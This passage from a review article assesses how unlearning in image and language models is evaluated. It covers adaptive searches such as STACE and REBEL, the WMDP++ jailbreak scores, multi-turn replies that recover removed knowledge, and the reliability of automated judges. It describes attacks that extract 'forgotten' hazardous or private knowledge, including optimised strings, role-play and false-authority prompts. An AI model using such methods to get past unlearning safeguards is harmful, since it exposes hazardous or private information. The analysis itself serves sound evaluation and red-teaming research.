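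It is also unclear how much STACE gains from reading its own results. For eight of the ten concepts in the main setup, the first hypothesis succeeded, before there were any results to read. Superman took four rounds and Mickey two, so feedback may help with harder concepts. No published comparison removes the summaries of earlier rounds, which would test this directly.

The evidence that the debate helps is also weak. Without the critic, 63% of hypotheses succeeded, compared with 68% after two rounds of debate and 62% after three. With about 100 hypotheses in each condition, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

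### Is it worth 81 cents?

A round of STACE costs about 8 cents, and a run of ten rounds costs 81 cents. Xue and colleagues put the cost of each successful hypothesis at 19 cents, which matches the 42% success rate in their cost experiment. A version with larger language models cost 49 cents per success and did no better. The estimates seem to include language model fees but not the computing time for the images.

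Without reported costs for the baselines, the exact price of the improvement can't be calculated. Even if Ring-A-Bell were free, the 22 extra images would have cost about 37 cents each. A search that finds Mickey in 20 images is well worth 81 cents to a studio, since most other methods find him in three or fewer. For nudity or violence, STACE is worth adding to a cheaper method but would be a poor replacement for it. At these prices, cost is less of a concern than whether the images STACE flags really show the target.

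### One flagged image in ten

The hypothesis-level rate is sensitive to a judge's mistakes, because a single wrongly flagged image makes the whole hypothesis count as a find. Suppose none of the ten images shows Mickey, and the judge wrongly sees him in 5% of such images. If its errors are independent, the chance of a false find is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Ten useless hypotheses would then produce about four false finds. With an error rate of 1%, each useless hypothesis would still have an almost 10% chance of producing a false find. If the 5% rate applied to the main setup, the reported 68% would mean that only about 47% of hypotheses led to a real find.

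STACE partly guards against this by accepting the vision-language model's verdict only when its reported confidence is at least 80%. That threshold doesn't show how often confident verdicts are wrong, and the nudity detector has no threshold at all. Xue and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate or any human check. Their comparison with the baselines is less vulnerable to such errors because it uses the image-level rate, to which a 5% error rate would add at most five percentage points.

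Their own results suggest that the judge's false-positive rate on characters is below 5%. Under UCE, it flagged none of the 200 images from the tests for Mickey and Superman. If those images are typical, the rate is probably below 1.5%, which would limit false finds to about 14% of hypotheses. But those images may have been easy to reject. The rate could be higher for harder images, such as a man in a red cape, or for concepts with no clear boundary, such as "violence".

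An adaptive search can make the judge's errors worse. If the judge mistakes a caped man for Superman, the summary records a success, and the proposer may prompt for more caped men. The errors are then no longer independent, and the search has found a weakness in the judge.

In the example with a 5% error rate, requiring two flagged images out of ten would lower the false-find rate from 40% to 9%, but it would also miss more real leaks. A hypothesis that brings Mickey back in 10% of images has a 65% chance of producing at least one such image in ten, but only a 26% chance of producing two or more. A better rule is to rerun each successful hypothesis with new random seeds and have a person check the flagged images. Checking 100 images at five seconds each would take about eight minutes.

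### Evolving prompts for text models

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive search to language models. For each question, one model writes 1,500 altered versions of the original prompt, and a judge scores the answers for leakage. The program keeps the 20 prompts whose answers leaked the most and generates 80 variations of each, then repeats this with smaller numbers. It stops when an answer's leakage score is high enough or after 4,220 prompts.

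The table shows the share of 400 *TOFU* questions for which each approach got at least one leak. The repeated prompt had 1,000 attempts and no feedback.

| Unlearning method | Original question | One prompt, 1,000 answers | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

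REBEL found more surviving knowledge in every case, and the extra attempts probably don't explain the difference. Going from 500 to 1,000 answers raised NPO's rate by only one point, so sampling the same prompt 4,220 times would have added little. The new wordings helped, but a fair test of whether the feedback also helped would compare REBEL with 4,220 independently written prompts.

The prompt-writing model sees the correct answer, so it can put the answer or a clue into the prompt. Some of the leaks may also be lucky guesses, and the main results don't include a retrained reference model to show how many.

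### The worst of three attacks

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tried a similar adaptive method, PAIR, in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* but abandoned it because its prompts gave away answers. Some of the attacking model's prompts contained the answer before the question, which a check could catch, but indirect hints were too frequent for a simple check to handle.

WMDP++, the benchmark they released in August, uses three other attacks. One is the optimised string of Łucki and colleagues, which requires access to the unlearned model's weights. The other two put the question at the end of a scripted conversation. The benchmark's Max-JB score is the highest accuracy that any single attack reaches on the full question set.

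This rule is much less sensitive to luck than counting a question as recovered if any attack succeeds on it. A model guessing among four options would get 58% of questions right at least once in three independent attempts, but its best score over three complete runs of the 1,273 biology questions would be about 26%. However, the rule can miss surviving knowledge, since two attacks may recover different halves of it and each score only 50%.

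The benchmark also tests for collateral damage with boundary questions, which cover safe subjects close to the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 of these questions on biology and 100 on computer security. These are the biology results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. OrthoGrad is designed to keep the updates for forgetting from interfering with the retain set.

| Model | Plain WMDP questions | Max-JB | Boundary questions |
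|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO appear equally effective on plain questions, but an attack restored most of the original accuracy under SimNPO and almost none under RMU. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge more robustly. But RMU also reduced this model's boundary score to about the level of guessing, so the model that resisted the attacks had also lost nearly all the related biology the test measures.

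All the high Max-JB scores in the table come from the optimised string. Neither conversational attack raised the score of any of these Llama models above 26%. The high scores matter for a model with public weights, but someone who could only chat with the model would have recovered almost nothing with these attacks. Feng and colleagues found that an optimised string can also carry information of its own.

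Max-JB is supposed to measure the worst case, but it leaves out the plain questions. After unlearning with SimNPO, Zephyr, another language model, scored 45.6% on plain biology questions and 41.4% on Max-JB, so unlearning looked more successful on Max-JB than on plain questions.

The boundary scores have problems too. GPT-5.2 had instructions to write the biology questions at doctoral level, yet the original Llama model answered all of them correctly. The same Llama model got only 75% on school and college biology. The wording of the options may give the answers away. A human expert checked only the computer security questions.

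A model can score low on boundary questions and still have most of the knowledge they test. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr scored 28% on these questions, but 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. It had trouble using the knowledge without those examples. A developer could easily mistake the low score for permanent damage.

### Telling the model that it is wrong

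People don't need optimised strings to ask a second question. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether ordinary replies bring knowledge back. Their paper appeared in March. They asked WMDP questions and then replied in one of three ways:

- They told the model that its wrong answer was wrong and asked again.
- They did the same but removed the option it had chosen.
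- They asked it to reconsider, without saying whether it had been right.

The table gives the biology results for Llama. The third column of results covers only the questions the model had got wrong.

| Model | First answer | After "wrong" | Second choice, first option removed | After "reconsider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 59.2% | 67.5% | 41.5% |
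| NPO | 24.9% | 69.7% | 60.3% | 47.8% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 31.9% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

NPO's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 69.7% with the reply "wrong", but that reply rules out one of four options, so a model that guessed and switched to another option whenever it was wrong would reach 50%. The request to reconsider doesn't rule out any option and still raised NPO's accuracy to 47.8%, which is better evidence that knowledge survived. The effect was much weaker on Zephyr, where NPO's accuracy went from 24.7% to 25.1%.

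When told its answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it only 18% of the time. Pan and Wang call this rigidity and warn against mistaking it for forgetting. But when they removed the model's first answer from the options and forced it to choose again, it did only slightly better than guessing, so rigidity can't explain all of its resistance.

In another experiment, the model answered five other questions before the test question and was corrected after each wrong answer. The five came from either WMDP or MMLU's sociology questions, and were either multiple-choice or open-ended. For Llama unlearned with NPO, all four combinations raised accuracy from 25.3% to between 29% and 32%. Sociology questions helped about as much as biology questions, so the model can't have learned the answers from the earlier questions.

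A second turn may restore the ability to choose an option as well as access to biology, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the recovery. Before any conversation, the gradient-ascent and NPO versions of Llama scored 25% and 28% on the general MMLU questions, compared with 57% for the original, so they had become almost useless at multiple-choice questions on any subject. Testing general questions with the same three replies would help to separate the two effects.

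The conversations also revealed damage to unrelated knowledge that single questions had missed. The Llama model unlearned with RMU scored 55% on MMLU when asked directly and 61% after five sociology questions, but 23% after five biology questions from WMDP. A user who touched on the removed subject could then get wrong answers about other subjects.

### Comparing models after a search

Adaptive search can find failures that nobody thought to list, but it also gives each model a different test, which can make results hard to compare across models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities. They liken some published comparisons to comparing a two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with a three-year rate for another.

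Search effort can determine whether an evaluation finds a leak. At a leak rate of 0.1%, 100 independent attempts would probably find nothing, while 4,220 would almost certainly find a leak. The result also depends on the judge's threshold. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which uses a search modelled on REBEL, counts an answer as a leak if the judge scores it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas REBEL treats scores up to 0.3 as low and has the prompt writer change the prompt substantially.

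To compare two unlearned models, a developer could search both with the same budget, pool the successful prompts and run the whole pool on each model. The prompts found on model A will make model B look better, because the search selected them for working on A. The fairest comparison is between how well A's prompts work on B and how well B's prompts work on A.

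## How far automated judges agree with people

An automated evaluation can go wrong in three places. The probes may miss an affected concept. For example, removing Pikachu also damaged the model's handling of bananas, which a list of cartoon characters would not test. The reference answers may be wrong, as were 16% of LUCID's answers about the Harry Potter books. The judge may also misread the output, for example by identifying any mouse in white gloves as Mickey.

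Missing probes make unlearning look better than it was, because leaks and damage go undetected. Wrong reference answers mostly add noise, and a judge can err in either direction. A good result for one part of the evaluation is weak evidence about the others, since even a perfect judge can't report a leak that no probe produced.

### Four experiments at five cents a task

Rinberg and colleagues had people check RippleBench-Maker, their tool for generating questions from Wikipedia. They recruited 61 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected 5,249 responses. Three workers did each task and were paid five cents each, so the responses cost about $260 before fees.

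About half of the responses concerned school topics such as photosynthesis. The rest answered questions from the biology benchmark built from WMDP. The study used only the questions that a Claude model had classed as easy, because few workers could judge one on cyclin-dependent kinase. It therefore provides little evidence about agreement on specialist knowledge, which a developer removing hazardous biology most wants to remove.

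| What the workers did | Correct, school topics | Correct, easy biology |
|---|---|---|
| Chose which of two articles was closer to a topic | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| Answered a generated question with the extracted facts in view | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| Answered a generated question without the facts | 46.3% | 47.6% |
| Matched an article excerpt to one of four topics | 90.1% | 85.2% |
| Matched a question to one of four topics | 84.6% | 95.8% |

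The first row tests the choice of neighbours. The 43.1% agreement is low partly because workers could also answer that the two articles were equally close or that they didn't know the topic, and on school topics they did so 40% of the time. When they did pick an article, they agreed with the program's ranking 71% of the time on school topics and 81% on biology. Agreement reached 85% to 97% when one article was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, so the program can tell near articles from far ones. Agreement fell to chance when both were distant. Nobody asked the workers to name neighbours that the program had missed, so the experiment can't show whether the program's lists are complete.

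The next two rows test the reference answers. Showing workers the facts raised accuracy by about 25 points, which shows that the questions depend on those facts. But workers who could read the facts still disagreed with the reference answer 28% of the time on school topics and 22% on biology. Some were probably careless, and some reference answers may be wrong. All three workers choosing the same "wrong" option would suggest a bad reference answer, but Rinberg and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The experiment also didn't check the extracted facts against the Wikipedia article.

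Accuracy hardly changed with distance from the topic, which supports comparing questions at different distances. Rinberg and colleagues also use this result to argue that question quality doesn't explain the "bomb-next-door" gap. That goes too far, because the workers in this experiment answered only generated questions, not WMDP's own.

The article-matching result is weaker support than it looks for Rinberg and colleagues' view that the extracted facts are specific to their topics. By their description, the workers read up to 5,000 characters of the article itself, and a Wikipedia article usually names its subject in the first sentence, so the workers may have recognized the topic without relying on the extracted facts.

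In the last row, which covers school topics, single workers matched the question to its topic 84.6% of the time, and a majority vote of three did so 85.0% of the time. If the workers had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so they must have made mistakes on the same questions. Rinberg and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that some questions fit more than one topic. For example, a question about DNA could belong to "Evolution" as easily as to "Cell".

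None of these experiments tested a judge. With multiple-choice questions, a program only has to compare the model's letter with the reference answer.

### Shared words and shared facts

Free-form answers need a judge, and ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, takes the least compute. Two answers to questions from *TOFU* show that it can give a wrong answer a high score and a correct answer a low one.

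Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, asked a small Llama model what language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in. The reference answer is that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." This answer is correct, but its ROUGE score was 0.20, compared with 1.00 for the model's answer before unlearning.

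The other answer comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, where an unlearned model was asked what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents did for a living. According to the reference, his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model called the father a renowned architect and the mother a respected journalist. Both professions are wrong, but 11 of the reference's 14 words appear in the model's answer in the same order, giving a ROUGE score of 0.79. An evaluator relying on ROUGE would record the correct answer as forgotten and the invented one as a leak.

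Other standard measures also missed the first leak. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 because the model had become more likely to word the answer differently. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning. They also show a model that scored zero on all three of their measures, which would indicate perfect forgetting, although gradient ascent had reduced it to repeating the word "always".

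They explain that the rewording happens because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Lowering one answer's probability raises others, and most of the increase goes to answers that were already likely, which are often paraphrases.

To detect this, Li and colleagues had a language model rate answers from 0 to 5 on two scales. One measures whether the answer is fluent and logical, and the other how much its meaning differs from that of the original answer. They also compared NPO's answers with those of a retrained reference model. NPO's answers stayed considerably closer in meaning to the originals, so guessing alone can't explain the result, though "English" could have been a lucky guess.

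They cite earlier research that found language-model judges agree with people more closely than the usual measures do, but that research concerned the general quality of chatbots' answers. Recognising a leaked fact is a different task, and a judge that gives high scores to fluent, relevant answers might well score the architect and the journalist too generously.

### When the right label is missing

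CLIP has a similar weakness as a judge of images. It gives each label $i$ on the evaluator's list a similarity $s_i$ to the picture. With the scaling that CLIP normally uses, these become percentages by the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{100 s_i}}{\sum_j e^{100 s_j}}.$$

The percentages always add up to 100, whatever the picture shows. Suppose an unlearned generator draws a plain grey cartoon mouse without Mickey's gloves or any of his other features. The similarities in this table are invented.

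| Label | Similarity | With three labels | With "a cartoon mouse" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 0.21 | 94% | 1% |
| Donald Duck | 0.18 | 5% | under 1% |
| Goofy | 0.17 | 2% | under 1% |
| A cartoon mouse | 0.26 | not listed | 99% |

The picture and its similarity to "Mickey Mouse" are the same in both columns. The 94% means only that a duck and a dog fit the picture even worse than Mickey does. An evaluator who read it as confidence that Mickey was present would wrongly report a leak.

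Adding near alternatives to the list helps. Requiring a minimum similarity before counting a match also helps, but someone has to set that minimum using pictures that people have labelled. When an assistant model supplies the labels, as in the tests by Yeats and colleagues, its mistakes affect both the judging and the choice of neighbours.

### Seven out of ten

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* shows that a result can depend heavily on a judge that people have barely checked. The researchers made a three-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn two of the fictitious authors in *TOFU*, then compared two scores. Forget quality measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a retrained model, and 1 is the best score. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that produced a leak, according to a judge model. The prompts cover 40 questions and eight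 styles, such as role-play and false claims of authority.

| Method | Forget quality | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also trains the model on plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect standard score but lowered the attack success rate by only 13 percentage points, from 87.5% before unlearning. Some of the knowledge clearly survived, since the SimNPO model gave one author's birthplace word for word when a prompt claimed that the question was for academic research.

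How much survived is less certain, because the researchers report no attacks on a retrained model for comparison. The threshold for a leak is also low, at 0.2 out of 1, and the search retries prompts that fail, so false alarms can accumulate.

To check the judge, one of the researchers read ten answers without seeing its scores, and the two agreed on seven. The researchers had picked the ten to cover every method and style of prompt, but even if the sample had been random, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement would run from 35% to 93%. The researcher who read the answers found leaks in six of them, so a judge that answered "leak" every time would have agreed on six.

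The judge's worst mistake was giving 0.739 to the answer about the architect and the journalist. It also flagged an answer that made one of the authors an expert on computer programming, which scored 0.213. In the third disagreement, the model revealed a fact about an author's identity, but the answer scored 0.190, just below the threshold. The researchers suggest calibrating the threshold, which would help a little, but no threshold gets more than eight of these ten answers right, because the answer about the architect and the journalist scored higher than five of the six real leaks.

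As a second check, the researchers compared the judge's scores with ROUGE across 1,280 answers and found a correlation of 0.924. They read this as support for the judge, but it may equally mean that the judge, like ROUGE, gives high scores to answers with the right words and the wrong facts. Both scored the architect and journalist examples too highly. Only a comparison with people's judgments can distinguish between these explanations, and ten answers are too few for that.

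ROUGE may also have distorted the paper's test in other languages. The researchers asked the same questions in seven languages and counted an answer as a leak if its ROUGE score was above 0.3. They found leaks in 10% of the German answers and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. An answer in Hindi shares almost no words with an English reference, even if it names the right city. The paper doesn't mention translating the answers before scoring them, so the absence of detected leaks in those three languages may be due more to their scripts than to forgetting.

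### Judging what can still be deduced

A model can also reveal a fact without stating it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They built an evaluation that looks for retained facts from which the unlearned one can be inferred.

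For each target fact, the program draws a small graph of related facts out of the unlearned model:

1. It starts from the subject of the fact, such as Mount Fuji, and takes nearby people, places and things from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million facts.
2. It asks the model whether each possible relation holds, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options.
3. It keeps a relation if "Yes" is the most probable answer and the model is confident enough.
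4. It repeats this from each new item, up to three steps from the subject, and deletes everything that doesn't lie on a path to the object of the target fact.

The measure of confidence is the entropy of the three probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as its answers spread out. The program keeps relations with an entropy of at most 1. A model that puts 90% on "Yes" and 10% on "No" has an entropy of 0.47, so the relation stays. At 50% "Yes", 30% "No" and 20% "Unknown", the entropy is 1.49, and the program drops it.

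A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads the graph and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly the target fact follows. Its instructions tell it to treat the graph as true and to use no other knowledge. The final score is the average relative fall in this rating,

$$\text{UES} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(G) - f(G')}{f(G)}\right],$$

where $f$ is the judge's rating, $G$ is the graph from the original model and $G'$ is the graph from the unlearned one. A fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6, and 1 would mean that nothing was left to deduce the fact from.

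Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on 200 facts and two models, in 40 combinations. Their standard test showed the judge only the target fact and the model's confidence in it. Also showing it the related facts lowered the score in every combination, usually by at least 20% and in more than half of them by over 30%. These falls are relative, and many of the scores were already low. For NPO on Llama, the score fell from 0.181 to 0.010 in one setup and from 0.690 to 0.585 in another. The median fall was about 0.08, so the standard test overestimated forgetting, though usually by a modest amount.

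Some of the remaining routes are convincing. One model no longer confirmed that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers, but still confirmed that he worked there. Others are closer to guesses. The judge decided that a model could still reveal which architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto because the model linked the architecture firm to a property company that owns the building, but a company can own buildings by many architects.

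A model that had never learned the target fact but knew related facts could still infer it in some of the same ways. Few people who wanted a model to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano would also want it to forget that Mount Fuji has a crater.

### Fifty facts and three students

Wei and colleagues tested whether the model's stated confidence was reliable, using questions about 370 true facts and 370 false ones. People verified the false ones. Llama was badly underconfident, with an average gap of 47.5 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Rescaling its probabilities reduced the gap to 3.1 points. They report this result for the original models, and unlearning could make their confidence unreliable again.

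To check the judge, three doctoral students followed the same instructions to rate results for 50 facts that the models knew, with random parts of each graph hidden. The paper describes the correlation between the students' average ratings and the judge's as strong, but the text gives no coefficient. Correlation also can't reveal a constant bias, because a judge that rated everything one point higher than the students did would still correlate perfectly with them.

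They also read the judge's explanations for all 50 facts and found no use of outside knowledge. In a sample this small, the true rate of such use could still be as high as 6%, and an explanation may leave out something that influenced the rating.

When the judge and the students disagreed, the students were sometimes wrong. In one case, the graph directly included the fact that the Polish district of Gmina Cybinka lies in Słubice County. The judge rated it 5, but the human rating was 0 because people had overlooked the fact among the 47 in the graph. In another case, the judge missed a three-step route that people had found. The judge seems to do better on large graphs and people on long chains of reasoning, so agreement with people is a poor substitute for accuracy when the task is this tedious.

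Building each graph takes about 20 seconds and judging it takes about 15, so a program can check 200 facts in about two hours.

### Whether the checks carry over

Together, these studies give decent evidence from school subjects and easy biology that a program can find topics close to a given one and write questions based on an article about them. This evidence probably carries over to Mickey Mouse, who has long Wikipedia articles of his own, though possibly with more mistakes, since LUCID made more with fiction than with news. None of the human checks shows that a list of neighbouring topics is complete for any concept, so nobody can assume that the list for a new concept is complete.

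The evidence for the judges carries over least to new concepts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* uses a judge that the researchers trained on *TOFU*, so it would need new training before it could judge answers about anyone else. The method of Wei and colleagues needs a public database that covers the target, which rules out most private people. The target must also fit into a statement such as "A plays for B", so the method can't handle Van Gogh's brushwork. For pictures, HUB's vision-language judge misread about one test image in six, and it could do worse on a character with many lookalikes.

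A judge that catches, say, 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean outputs on every concept would still be less trustworthy on some models than on others.

| Share of outputs that really leak | Agreement with people | Share of flagged outputs that really leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 15% |

In the second row, the judge agrees with people slightly more often than in the first, but five out of six of its alarms are false, and it would report a leak rate of almost 6% instead of 1%. The audit of ten answers resembles the first row because it contained six leaks. A well-unlearned model is closer to the second row, so its evaluator needs to know how often the judge raises false alarms on the concept being tested. For Mickey, the evaluator would need to show the judge many other cartoon mice to find this out.
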